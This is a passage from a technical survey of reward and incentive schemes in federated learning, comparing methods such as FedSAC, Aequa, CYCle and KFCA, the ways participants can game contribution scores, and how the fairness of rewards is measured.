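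If everyone reaches the best model eventually, the incentive to contribute must come from getting a good model sooner. Wu and colleagues argue that participants who leave early miss out on the best model. But a participant can save the reference model when it arrives and ignore the weaker updates that follow. At *q* = 0.01, one of the values Wu and colleagues tested, a free-rider has a 63% chance of receiving the reference model at least once in the last 100 rounds. In *Aequa*, Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025) criticise the method for this reason.

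The experiments used 50 participants. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the lowest contributor received about 9% of the updates in each round. Without recovery, its model was only 4.6% accurate at *κ* = 0 and 19.2% accurate at *κ* = 0.8. Recovery at *q* = 0.01 raised participants' accuracy but lowered the correlation between contribution and reward from 0.88 to 0.61.

Wu and colleagues also counted how many participants received a model at least as accurate as the one they trained alone. All participants did in 17 of 29 combinations of dataset and data split. When each participant had data from only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, just 46% did, but the figure was no higher than 2% for any competing method.

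### Dividing up one network

The server can avoid sending participants conflicting versions of a model by giving each of them a part of the same network. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FedSAC*, choose the parts by how much each neuron matters:

1. The server switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the validation loss rises. It scales these figures so that the whole network's importance adds up to 100.
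2. It gives each participant a budget of 100 · exp(*β c_i*) / max_j exp(*β c_j*), where *c_i* is the contribution score. At *β* = 10, a participant whose score is 0.1 below the best gets a budget of 37.
3. It fills the budget with neurons, beginning with the least important. A low contributor therefore receives many neurons that matter little.
4. Participants train their parts. The server averages each parameter over only those participants that had it.

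The third step keeps more of the network in training. If low contributors received only a few important neurons, only the top contributors would update most of the other neurons.

With ten participants and a small network, FedSAC's highest accuracy was slightly above that of federated averaging in all 15 combinations of dataset and data split. When participants had very different amounts of CIFAR-10 data, FedSAC reached 48.6%, federated averaging 48.4% and the best standalone model 41.2%. Removing the allocation step lowered FedSAC's accuracy in every case, and on one split of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images it fell from 87.9% to 71.0%.

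Wang and colleagues prove that a participant with a larger budget gets a model with a lower loss, but their condition holds only when the loss curves equally steeply in every direction, which is not true of any practical neural network. The method also needs validation data. They set aside a tenth of the training examples for this, but real participants would have to hand over some of their records or find a public substitute. *FedRAC* (2026) argues that existing methods train some neurons more often than others and give low contributors too little early on, and proposes allocating parts of the model on a rolling basis.

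Aequa gives participants models of different quality only after training is over. It uses a slimmable network, which still works when the server removes part of every layer. Each narrower version is part of every wider one, so the half-width network contains the quarter-width network. In every local training step, a participant updates the full network and one narrower version of random width, so that the narrower versions learn to make predictions without the missing parts.

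After training, the server uses the accuracy of the network at each width to search for the assignment of widths that best fits the contribution scores. The top contributor always gets the full network. The server has a limited set of widths and must pick the nearest, so rewards follow contributions only approximately. It should round up for hospital B, because the group is unstable if B gets less than 24 points.

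The narrowest version of the network is the smallest reward a participant can receive. In some tests where a few participants held most of the data, that version was still a better model than the lowest contributors had earned. Tastan and colleagues had to allow networks a tenth of the full width to spread the rewards properly.

Every participant in Aequa trains the full network and could keep it. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that each participant trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot inspect. Every hospital would need suitable hardware and would have to trust its manufacturer. Tastan and colleagues also extend the method to give rewards during training.

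With 50 participants that joined different shares of the rounds, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6% under Aequa, 83.7% under federated averaging with extra local training, 82.6% under Wu and colleagues' method, and 56.0% under CGSV.

### Choosing partners without a server

Groups that do not trust any central server can let participants decide whom to help. In *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), each participant keeps its own model and trains it to imitate the others' predictions on its own examples. Encryption hides the examples from the participants making the predictions.

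Each hospital scores every partner separately. Suppose hospital A is judging B. A calculates how its model would change if it learned from its own correct labels, and how it would change if it imitated B. The mismatch between the two is

*s* = (1 − cos(*change from labels*, *change from imitating B*)) / 2

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. B's reputation with A is 1 if *s* is below a lower threshold, 0 if it is above an upper one, and in between it falls in a straight line. A then uses the reputation twice. It sets how much weight A gives to B's predictions, and it is also the probability that A will help B in a given round. At fixed intervals everyone must help everyone, so a participant with a poor reputation has a chance to recover.

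A and C may disagree about B because each judges B using data from its own patients. No one sets a reward level. A specialist clinic could have a low reputation with hospitals that never see the kind of case it treats.

The main experiments used five participants and CIFAR-10. In the split below, one participant had 60% of the images and the others had 10% each. The gain is the improvement over a participant's standalone model, and the spread is the standard deviation of the five gains, in percentage points.

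| Method | Average accuracy | Average gain | Spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging | 90.2% | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Encrypted imitation, equal weights | 75.4% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Encrypted imitation with CYCle | 76.7% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Of the three methods, only CYCle let the largest participant do better than it did alone. This helps keep that participant in the group, but CYCle lowers average accuracy by 13 points. Under federated averaging, the largest participant could avoid its loss by continuing to use its own model, as Tastan and colleagues acknowledge, and the other four would keep their large gains.

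Most of that drop in accuracy comes from learning by imitation rather than from choosing partners. When participants exchanged model updates directly, on a different uneven split, average accuracy was 81.8% without CYCle and 81.1% with it, and the spread fell from 3.5 to 2.6. Direct exchange is probably the better choice for groups that can accept its privacy risk. The encrypted version is practical only for fewer than about ten participants.

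Tastan and colleagues also prove that when two participants each estimate an average, the chance that CYCle improves on working alone stays above a minimum, however different their data is. Under federated averaging, that chance can fall towards zero. But the minimum is at most 12.5%, which is little reassurance to a hospital deciding whether to join.

### Giving synthetic data or predictions

Participants can also be rewarded with artificial data instead of a model. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Tay and colleagues that trains a generative model on all the participants' data. The model produces artificial examples, and participants whose data is closer to the real distribution receive more of them. Recipients can use the examples to train any kind of model, and the server can adjust a reward by changing the number of examples. But the method pools everyone's data, as Wang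 and colleagues point out, so it suits a group with a trusted central party rather than ordinary federated learning. Artificial patient records may also reveal something about the real ones.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, need neither data nor updates from participants:

1. A trusted host sends everyone a set of public, unlabelled examples.
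2. Each participant returns its model's predictions.
3. For each example, the host averages the predictions, giving more weight to some models than to others. The weights add up to 1.
4. A participant's contribution is its average weight. The top contributor receives the combined predictions for every example, and the others receive a share in proportion to their contributions.
5. Participants train their own models further on a mixture of their private data and the predictions they received.

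Suppose three hospitals have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the host has 10,000 public scans. The hospitals receive 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 predictions, respectively. Hu and colleagues also let participants buy more predictions. If the third hospital pays 0.1, on a scale where the full set is worth 1, it receives another 1,250 predictions, and the other two hospitals split the money five to three. Payments require an exchange rate between predictions and money, but the host can leave them out without affecting the rest of the method.

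The average weight is the participant's Shapley value, because the value of a coalition is the sum of its members' weights. This makes scoring very fast, but the score doesn't account for overlap. If two hospitals have identical models, their combined credit depends entirely on how the host sets the weights.

The number of predictions also controls model quality only crudely, because 4,000 predictions may train a model nearly as well as 10,000. Hu and colleagues prove that participants do no worse than before, apart from an error term that depends on the quality of the combined predictions and on how much each participant's data differs from the public examples. They report that participants consistently improved in practice but give no figures.

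### Whether withholding harms the best model

If participants train weaker models, the updates they send back may be worse for everyone. Tastan and colleagues' Aequa experiments compare the accuracy of methods that withhold the full model from some participants during training with the accuracy of methods that give everyone the full model until training ends.

| Method | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, uneven |
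|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging | 90.0% | 74.7% | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| CGSV | 61.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 88.4% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 43.4% |
| Aequa | 90.8% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 63.4% |

Withholding whole updates did little harm when data was evenly distributed among participants, since any selection of updates carries roughly the same information. With uneven data, it lowered performance on CIFAR-10 by 28 points, because leaving out one participant can remove most of the group's information about a class.

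CGSV did badly everywhere, which is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found in 2021. Their networks had only two or three layers, and the CYCle experiments used a similarly simple one for CGSV because it works better with simple networks. Network size can't fully explain the difference, because FedSAC's tests also used a small network, and when participants had very different amounts of CIFAR-10 data, the best accuracy under CGSV was 34.6%, below the 41.2% of the best standalone model. Wang and colleagues chose each method's settings for fairness, which may have lowered CGSV's accuracy.

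A result like that defeats the purpose of the scheme, because the top contributor, whom unequal rewards are supposed to attract, would do better by not joining. Before adopting any method that withholds during training, a group should run ordinary federated averaging on similar data and check that the method's best reward model performs nearly as well.

Aequa largely avoids the problem because nobody trains on a weakened model. FedSAC sends out weakened models, but its participants all work on parts of one network, so the server still combines updates to the same parameters. This probably explains why FedSAC's accuracy stayed close to that of federated averaging.

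### Repairing a weakened model

A hospital that receives a weak model can train it further on its own patients' records. How much this helps depends on what the server withheld. In the noise scheme, it should not help at all. To ensure this, Sim and colleagues add no noise to the recipient's own records, so the model has already learned everything in them.

Wu and colleagues' method has a similar property, since every participant's own update is always part of its average. Under CGSV, a participant is supposed to apply only the entries it receives, but it could replace the zeros with entries from its own update. It would then recover some of what can be learned from its own data, but nothing from the others' data. In the MNIST example, participant 3 would be adding entries learned from wrong labels.

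Extra training can even make a model worse. In Xu and colleagues' test with uneven classes, participants in federated averaging trained a good shared model once more on their own digits. Their average accuracy was then 53%, the same as if they had never worked together. A participant with images of only one or two digits had probably made its model worse at recognizing the others. A hospital might accept this if it sees only one kind of patient, but it couldn't use local training to restore the model's ability to recognize diseases that it has no examples of.

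Some forms of weakening look easier to undo than others. Karimireddy and colleagues suggested adding noise directly to the parameters of a finished model. The noisy model is still close to a good one, so a little training on almost any relevant data might restore its accuracy. A narrow network from Aequa is harder to repair, because the recipient can add the missing neurons but has to train them on its own data. Under FedSAC, a participant could save the parts it receives at different times and assemble a fuller network, though the older parts would be out of date. A hospital that receives 4,000 predictions from Hu and colleagues' host could train a model on them and use it to label the other 6,000 scans. Recipients might also pool their weakened models.

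In practice, the server should measure rewards after local training. If hospital B's model has a gain of 24 points on delivery and 27 after a day of training on B's own scans, B's real reward is 27. The server can estimate the gain after training by asking participants to try a few weakened models early in the project, or by running the same test on public data divided in a similar way. It should compare the result with a standalone model that has had just as much training. Otherwise, the measured reward may include an improvement that the hospital could have made alone.

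### Choosing a method

Aequa has the best recent results, and a group of institutions that already has protected hardware should probably start with it. If the group lacks that hardware but has validation data, FedSAC is a reasonable choice for small networks. The other methods suit narrower circumstances.

| Method | What sets the quality | What it requires | What the theory guarantees | Where it fits best |
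|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in others' data | Amount of noise | Pooled data, a Bayesian model and repeated training | The exact target, in information gain | Small models and a trusted central party |
| Part of the combined update (CGSV) | Number of entries sent | Individual updates | Lower loss for higher scorers, under restrictive conditions | Small networks, similar data and no validation set |
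| Some participants' updates (Wu and colleagues) | Number of updates averaged | Individual updates and any contribution score | The best model for everyone in the limit, for simple losses | Fairly even data, if late access for everyone is acceptable |
| Parts chosen by importance (FedSAC) | Total importance of the neurons | Validation data and repeated tests of neurons | Lower loss for higher scorers, in a special case only | Small networks with a trusted validation set |
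| Widths of one network (Aequa) | Width of the network | Protected hardware at every participant | Rewards that follow scores exactly, if every level is available | Institutions that cannot give up accuracy |
| Choice of partners (CYCle) | Each partner's opinion | Encrypted predictions or direct exchange of updates | A small minimum chance of improvement, for two participants | Small groups with no trusted server |
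| Synthetic data | Number of examples | Pooled data and a good generative model | Depends on the generative model | Recipients that want to train their own kind of model |
| Combined predictions (Hu and colleagues) | Number of predictions | Public unlabelled examples and a trusted host | No loss from joining, apart from an error term | Participants with different models that will not share updates |

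## Preventing free-riding, copied data and inflated scores

A participant can try to raise its reward without contributing more. The table lists the main ways to do this and a sign that may reveal each one. Honest participants with unusual data produce some of the same signs, so the server should treat a sign as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

| Manipulation | Possible sign | Defence |
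|---|---|---|
| Empty or random updates | The update is zero or unrelated to anyone else's | Almost any contribution score |
| Recycled updates | The update closely matches an earlier shared one | Compare each update with earlier ones |
| Updates tailored to the scoring rule | The score rises on a known test but not on a new one | A secret test set, and hiding updates until everyone has submitted |
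| Overstated amount of data | The participant's weight far exceeds its effect on the model | Audits, or weights that ignore reported counts |
| Exaggerated updates | The update is unusually large | Scale updates to equal length, or charge for size |
| Copied data | Two participants send nearly identical updates | Records of where data came from |
| Several identities | Accounts behave alike and have the same owner | Identity checks and contracts |
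| Pooling weakened models | Usually none that the server can see | Nested rewards and contracts |
| Overstated costs | The participant uses less data than similar ones | Penalties and payments |

### Updates that took no work

The simplest free-rider returns the shared model unchanged, so its update consists of zeros. Another sends random numbers. In a model with 100,000 parameters, a random update typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.003 with the group's update, so an agreement score exposes it immediately.

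Recycled updates are harder to catch. A free-rider can subtract the previous shared model from the current one to recover the group's last update, then send that back as its own. Training often continues in a similar direction from one round to the next, so the recycled update may agree well with the group's next one. It may even lower the validation loss, although the free-rider used no data to produce it.

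*ACE* (2024) describes a more sophisticated attack, in which a participant predicts the next shared model and builds its update from the prediction. The attack raised the participant's score under five scoring methods, on three datasets divided in three ways, with negligible overhead. None of six countermeasures worked well. The attack did not reduce the final model's performance, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

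### Updates tailored to the scoring rule

An attacker that knows how the server calculates scores can aim for a high score directly. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) tested two such attacks in groups of five. It assumed the attacker sees everyone else's updates before sending its own and has the server's validation data. This could happen if the attacker runs the server or intercepts the network traffic.

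In the first attack, the participant adjusts its update until it gets the highest possible score. On evenly divided census records, this roughly doubled its GTG-Shapley score in the third round and tripled its leave-one-out score, though the size of the effect varied a lot between runs. The attacker needed the whole validation set.

This attack can also improve the shared model, since an update scores higher when it lowers the validation loss. Pejo and colleagues argue that the attacker therefore deserves its higher score. But an update fitted to 500 known test scans may improve predictions on those scans and hardly any others. The group should set rewards using examples that no participant has seen, and replace those examples if they leak.

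The second attack lowered a rival's score using only 1% to 3% of the validation set. It worked best when data was uneven, because a rival with unusual data is easier to single out. A clinic with rare cases may be the easiest target. However, the attacker's own score fell by more than its rival's, and repeating the attack over many rounds visibly damaged the shared model.

The attacks change only the updates, although Pejo later described these results as manipulation through poisoned data. A server could make both attacks harder by having participants submit encrypted updates and decrypting them only when all have arrived. That doesn't help if the attacker runs the server, and it doesn't stop the prediction attack in *ACE*. Participants can also lie about their scores where secure aggregation makes them report their own.

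### Pulling the model towards one's own data

Some participants want a shared model that suits their own patients better than everyone else's. Under federated averaging, the easiest way to get one is to overstate how much data they have. If the district hospital with 1,500 of the group's 10,000 scans claims to have 15,000, its weight in the average rises from 15% to 64%.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* warns that when rewards depend on participants' own reports, their best strategy is to report an excellent contribution and skip the training. Trusted hardware could verify the number of scans, but not their quality. Capping each participant's weight limits the damage without any checks.

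A participant can get the same effect by multiplying its update. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example with four participants and a model that has one parameter, *x*. Their losses are

*x*², (*x* − 1)² + 1, 3(*x* − 2)² + 2 and (*x* − 0.5)² + 3

The average loss is lowest at *x* = 5/4. If the first participant triples its updates, training settles at *x* = 15/16. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the third participant's rises from 3.69 to 5.39, and the average rises from 2.47 to 2.62. The first participant is correcting what it sees as a model fitted to other people's data, and doesn't intend to harm anyone.

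Chakarov and colleagues discourage this with a payment in every round:

*p_i* = *C* · ( ‖*m_i*‖² − average of ‖*m_j*‖² over the other participants )

Here ‖*m_i*‖ is the length of participant *i*'s update and *C* sets the size of the payment. Participants with larger updates than the others pay, those with smaller updates receive money, and the payments add up to zero. If everyone else is honest, a participant does best by sending an update very close to its true one. The proof requires each participant's loss to have a single lowest point.

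They tested the rule on neural networks, which do not meet that condition. Three participants trained models to recognise handwritten characters, classify the sentiment of tweets and predict the next character in Shakespeare. Without payments, one participant could gain by scaling up its updates, though the gain was small for the tweet task. Large enough payments removed the gain on all three tasks.

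The rule charges for an update's length, whatever the reason for it. A clinic whose patients differ from everyone else's may send large updates because the shared model still works badly for them, and it would have to pay for those updates. Groups that don't use money can scale all updates to the same length, as CGSV does, but this also discards evidence that an honest participant has more to teach the model. They can instead take the median of each parameter's changes, which reduced the effect of exaggeration compared with averaging in Chakarov and colleagues' tests.

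### Copied data and several identities

Suppose two participants hold the same data, which is worth 10 whether one or both contribute it. Whoever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. If one participant registers under two identities, each of the three identities comes first in a third of the joining orders and has a Shapley value of 3.33. Under a payment scheme, the participant with two identities collects 6.67 instead of 5, and the honest one loses the difference. With ten identities, the dishonest participant would collect 9.09.

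Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, show that this weakness of the Shapley value is general when data has diminishing returns. They compare it with the Banzhaf value, which averages a participant's marginal contribution over all coalitions with equal weight:

*β_i* = (1 / 2^(*n*−1)) · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ *v(S ∪ {i})* − *v(S)* ]

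In the example, two participants get 5 each. If one of them enters twice, the three identities get 2.5 each, so that participant still earns a total of 5. Entering three times earns only 3.75. Leave-one-out scores also remove the incentive to copy data, because every copy scores zero, but an honest participant with the same data scores zero too.

Model rewards do not add up in this way. Under the rule with *ρ*, all three identities have the top score and receive the best model, worth 10. The participant with two identities gains nothing from the second one, because it receives two copies of a model it would have received anyway.

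Entering twice can even lower a participant's reward, because it divides the participant's score between its identities. The next table shows the reward levels of hospitals A, B and C at *ρ* = 1 when one of them enters twice with identical data. For a hospital with two identities, the table shows the level each identity receives.

| Who enters twice | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 33 | 21 | 12 |
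| A | 33 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| B | 33 | 15.3 | 14.1 |
| C | 33 | 21 | 6 |

B and C get worse models if they enter twice, and A helps its rivals if it does the same. A can do better by giving its second identity only the data that overlaps with B's. A's main identity then has a Shapley value of 14 and B has 8, so B's level falls from 21 to 18.9 while A keeps the best model. This would matter if A and B competed for patients.

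Participants gain more from extra identities when scores measure agreement with the group. Suppose two hospitals send the update (1, 0) and a third sends (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), so the third hospital's cosine similarity with the group is 0.45 and the others' is 0.89. If the third hospital registers as three participants and sends the same update from each, the sum becomes (2, 3). Its similarity rises to 0.83, the top score, and the others' falls to 0.55.

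Copying someone else's data is a bigger threat to model rewards than copying one's own. In the two-participant example, one may have collected the data while the other obtained a copy. Their scores are equal, so both receive the best model. A value function based only on the data cannot identify who collected it, so the group needs records of where the data came from.

Identity checks are fairly easy for institutions because every member signs a contract. However, two hospitals with the same parent company may still qualify as separate participants. The group could score them as one participant, or at least agree on how to count them before training starts.

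### Pooling weakened models

Several low contributors, or one participant using several identities, could combine their weakened models to get a better one. Whether this works depends on how the server weakened the models.

In the earlier example of the noise scheme, a participant had ten measurements and the server added noise with a variance of 3.1 to the other 90, making them only as informative as 22 measurements without added noise. Suppose four such participants receive models based on the same 90 measurements, but with separately drawn noise. If they average what they learned from those measurements, the added variance falls to about 0.78, and the 90 become as informative as 51 without added noise. Each participant's information gain rises from 1.75 to 2.06, compared with 2.31 for the best model, even if they share nothing from their own measurements.

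The server can prevent participants from learning more by combining the models they receive as rewards. It uses the same noise for everyone at the same reward level, and for each lower level it adds more noise on top of the noise from the level above. A weaker model then contains nothing about the other participants' data that a stronger one lacks.

Partial updates raise the same issue. If the server sent each of four participants a random half of the entries, they could pool them to recover about 94% of the update. CGSV instead sends each participant the largest entries, so the 20% sent to one participant are a subset of the 60% sent to another, and pooling them gives only the 60%. The widths in Aequa are nested in the same way.

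Wu and colleagues' method is more exposed because it picks other participants' updates at random. In a group of 50, a low contributor might receive an average of 13 of the other 49 updates. Four such contributors would together cover about 71% of the updates in a round, although they could combine only their averages, not the individual updates.

If participants receive nested models, those who pool them get nothing better than the best model in the group. But a top contributor can still give its full model to someone else, and it loses nothing by doing so unless the two compete. Only a contract, or hardware that keeps the model locked, addresses this.

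### Reputation and exclusion

Early schemes tried to handle both low contributors and attackers with a single score. In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021), the server scores participants by agreement and sends them partial updates, much as in CGSV. The server also permanently excludes anyone whose score, or reputation, falls below 1/(3*N*), a third of an equal share among *N* participants.

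Xu and Lyu tested this on handwritten digits with ten honest participants. Free-riders that sent random numbers were removed within five rounds. When two attackers multiplied their updates by −100, honest participants still reached 92% to 94% accuracy, compared with 10% under federated averaging. Attackers that labelled every 1 as a 7 were harder to find, because their other labels were correct and their updates mostly agreed with everyone else's.

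With 11 such attackers and ten honest participants, accuracy stayed at 93.5%, but this may not mean the method worked. In further tests with attackers in the majority, the honest participants' reputations fell until the server excluded them. They then trained alone, where the attackers couldn't affect them, and their accuracy matched that of standalone models.

The server can exclude honest participants even when there is no attack. In the earlier example with nine similar hospitals and a clinic that treats a rare tumour, the clinic's similarity to the group starts at about 0.3. As its reputation falls, its update gets less weight in the combined update, which makes it even less similar to the group. If the updates keep pointing in the same directions, its reputation falls towards 2.4% of the total. This is below the 3.3% threshold for ten participants, so the server would permanently remove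 the only participant that can teach the model about the tumour.

Agreement scores remain attractive for finding bad data, as more recent tests show. Pejo and colleagues gave five participants similar photographs but replaced a rising share of their labels with random ones, from none for the first participant to all for the fifth. Under federated averaging, agreement scores fell steadily as that share rose, from 0.215 to 0.173. GTG-Shapley scores followed no clear order, and the fourth participant scored highest. A group could use agreement to decide whom to investigate and a different score to set rewards. Before excluding a participant, the group should check whether that participant's updates help on the cases the participant specialises in, and it should allow appeals against any exclusion.

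### Making honest cost reports pay

Participants can also free-ride by overstating their costs. FACT, the 2024 scheme by Bornstein and colleagues, discourages this with the penalty, fee and competition mentioned earlier. The penalty applies to participants who use a different amount of data than their reported cost implies. Under FACT's formula, reporting four times the real cost halves the implied amount.

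The fee equals what the participant is expected to gain by training with the group. After training, the server randomly divides participants into groups of three. In each group, the participant whose reported cost lies between the other two receives three times the average of the other participants' fees.

A participant's own fee doesn't affect its prize, so its report matters only through the chance of winning, which is

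2 · *F(c)* · [1 − *F(c)*]

where *F(c)* is the share of costs below the reported cost *c*. The chance is highest, at 50%, for a cost in the middle of the range. FACT assumes that participants know nothing about one another's costs, so each considers its own equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. From its point of view, its true cost is the middle of the range, and any other report lowers its chance of winning.

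Hospitals usually know more than that. A small clinic may be fairly sure that 90% of the group have lower costs than it does. If so, an honest report wins 18% of the time. Reporting a mid-range cost would win 50% of the time, but the clinic would then have to use more data or accept the penalty.

The experiments don't test this problem. When 16 participants trained models on photographs and handwritten digits, honest reports brought the largest average gains. But the simulated competition drew rivals' costs from a range centred on each participant's own true cost, which builds in the assumption that makes honesty advantageous. In a test with ten simulated hospitals diagnosing skin lesions, the hospitals' average loss, which counts both model error and data costs, was almost two-thirds lower than if they had worked alone.

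That figure is an average, and each participant's outcome depends on chance. In each group of three, the two participants that lose end up no better off than if they had trained alone, because the fee takes their whole gain. The scheme also depends on money throughout, assumes that the amount of data each participant uses is known, and does not cover false updates. It would be hard to adapt to a group that rewards its members only with models.

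### Scoring by agreement between pairs

KFCA, which *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* introduced in May 2026, scores updates without a validation set. For each parameter, a participant reports only whether its training raised or lowered the value. The server compares participants in pairs:

1. It picks a parameter and gives both participants one point if their answers match.
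2. It picks two other parameters, takes one participant's answer on the first and the other's on the second, and subtracts a point if those match.
3. It repeats this for many parameters and adds up the results.

The second step removes agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose honest participants get the right direction for 80% of parameters, their mistakes are independent, and rises and falls are equally common. Two honest participants match on the same parameter 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and on unrelated ones 50% of the time. The average scores against an honest partner are then as follows:

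| Strategy | Matches, same parameter | Matches, different parameters | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Train and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always answer "raised" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Train, then reverse every answer | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

If a fraction *λ* of the group reverses its answers, an honest participant's score in this example becomes 0.18 · (1 − 2*λ*). The score stays positive if fewer than half do so, but if more than half do, the honest minority gets negative scores. No method that only compares participants' answers can avoid this, because the server has no independent source of correct answers to check them against.

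An earlier method, Correlated Agreement, rewarded any consistent relationship between two participants' answers. A participant that reversed every answer was perfectly consistent, so it received full reward while damaging the model. KFCA prevents this by rewarding only matching answers, but it requires matches to be more common than chance and mismatches to be less common. With two possible answers, this holds if each participant is right more than half the time. The clinic with rare data may meet this condition but would probably still score lower than the others.

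The experiments included fine-tuning language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. In all four areas, honest participants scored highest, free-riders scored close to zero and participants that reversed their answers had strongly negative scores. In a factory test, five sites trained a model on 672 images to detect missing components on circuit boards, and KFCA gave the lowest score to the site with poor data. On handwritten digits, KFCA's scores were closer on average to exact Shapley values than those from Correlated Agreement, and took far less time to calculate.

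The proof assumes that a participant that does no work has no information about the right answers. The group's last update breaks this assumption because it is a reasonable guess at the next one. A free-rider could resend that update and earn a positive score, so the server should still compare new updates with those from earlier rounds.

The proof also assumes that participants receive payments in proportion to their scores. A group can use KFCA scores to set model rewards instead, but the guarantee may then not hold. For example, if rewards depend on each score relative to the highest, a participant may gain by giving false answers that lower a rival's score, even if they also lower its own.

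## Checking whether a reward scheme is fair and useful

A reward scheme can leave some participants worse off, or barely distinguish between them, even if the group chose its value function carefully, scored everyone accurately and guarded against cheating. To check for these problems, the group has to measure what each participant received. Most researchers summarise this in a single number, which is simple to calculate but easy to misread.

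### The usual test

The usual test is the correlation between the accuracy of participants' standalone models and the accuracy of the models they receive from the group:

*correlation* = Σ_i (*s_i* − *s̄*)(*a_i* − *ā*) / √[ Σ_i (*s_i* − *s̄*)² · Σ_i (*a_i* − *ā*)² ]

Here *s_i* is participant *i*'s standalone accuracy, *a_i* is the accuracy it receives, and the bars denote averages. The result lies between −1 and 1, and some papers multiply it by 100.

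*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) measured fairness with an early version of the correlation between contributions and rewards, which also counted how much each participant was willing to share. Xu and Lyu then defined collaborative fairness as this correlation. In 2025, Yu and colleagues still treated it as their most critical measure.

Suppose three hospitals have standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. One scheme gives them models with accuracies of 80.0%, 80.1% and 80.2%, so the strongest hospital gains almost nothing by joining. Another gives them 60%, 75% and 90%, so the weakest gains nothing. A third gives them 40%, 50% and 60%, so all three would do better alone. The correlation between standalone accuracy and the accuracy of the model received is 1 in every case, because it doesn't change when a scheme adds a fixed amount to everyone's accuracy,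 or widens or narrows all the gaps between participants by the same factor.

One very weak participant can also keep the correlation high when the scheme treats the others unfairly. If four hospitals with standalone accuracies of 20%, 80%, 81% and 82% receive models with accuracies of 30%, 90%, 88% and 86%, the correlation is 0.997, even though the scheme has reversed the order of the top three.

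Standalone accuracy is also a doubtful measure of contribution, as the clinic with the rare tumour shows. Researchers can use contribution scores instead, as Xu and colleagues did in a further test. But if the scheme used those same scores to set the rewards, the test only checks whether the server delivered the intended rewards. In a trial, researchers can avoid both problems by spoiling some participants' data themselves, so they know whose data is worst.

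### When participants are alike

Xu and colleagues report a score of −45.6, on a scale from −100 to 100, for federated averaging with ten participants and evenly divided handwritten digits. These participants differed little in strength. Their standalone accuracy averaged 91%, and the best participant was less than one point above that. The negative score therefore does not show that federated averaging favours the weakest participants.

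The correlation then depends mostly on chance. If ten participants' accuracies differed only by random error, nearly one run in five would give a score at least as far from zero as −45.6. The same method scored 0.85 with twenty participants and 18.5 on evenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs.

High scores can be just as misleading. Federated averaging sends everyone the same model, yet on CIFAR-10 with uneven classes it scored 98.8, almost as high as CGSV's 99.9. The score probably reflects the extra pass that participants made through their own data after receiving the model, which did the most damage to the models of those with few classes.

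Other papers use measures of equality, which are unsuitable for a different reason. Mukhtiar and colleagues list the variance and standard deviation of participants' accuracies, as well as Jain's index, which for *n* participants is

(Σ_i *a_i*)² / (*n* · Σ_i *a_i*²)

The index is 1 when everyone has the same accuracy. It gives 0.974 to a scheme that delivers 60%, 75% and 90% and also to one that delivers 40%, 50% and 60%, because it depends only on the proportions between the accuracies. Schemes that deliberately send out weaker models tend to score worse on these measures than schemes that treat everyone alike. Mukhtiar and colleagues also describe papers that correlate estimated Shapley values with exact ones, which tests the scoring but not the rewards. Readers therefore can't interpret a "fairness" figure without knowing what it compares.

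### Gains, ranks and costs

A better starting point is each participant's gain over its standalone model. *CYCle* (Tastan et al.) proposes reporting the average and standard deviation of these gains. The table shows both measures for the three hospitals and adds one more scheme.

| Accuracy received | Correlation | Gains, in points | Average gain | Spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80.0%, 80.1%, 80.2% | 1 | 20.0, 10.1, 0.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
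| 60%, 75%, 90% | 1 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 1 | −20, −20, −20 | −20 | 0 |

Tastan and colleagues want gains to have a high average and a small spread because together these make losses unlikely. If gains have a positive average *μ* and a standard deviation *ν*, the chance that a participant gains nothing or loses is at most *ν*² / (*ν*² + *μ*²). This limit is 49% for the first scheme in the table, which is little help when the group can check the list of gains directly.

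The spread should be read together with the average, as the last row shows. It also doesn't measure collaborative fairness, since it is zero when everyone gains ten points, including a free-rider. Tastan and colleagues considered correlating contributions with gains instead, but point out that strong participants are harder to improve. A hospital at 80% accuracy would have to rise above 90% to gain more than one that went from 60% to 70%. Counting the share of errors removed helps a little, because going from 80% to 90% removes half of the errors, while going from 60% to 70% removes only a quarter.

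A group should publish every participant's gain, because no single figure replaces the full list, and should look especially closely at the lowest. It should measure accuracy on each hospital's own patients as well as on a common test set.

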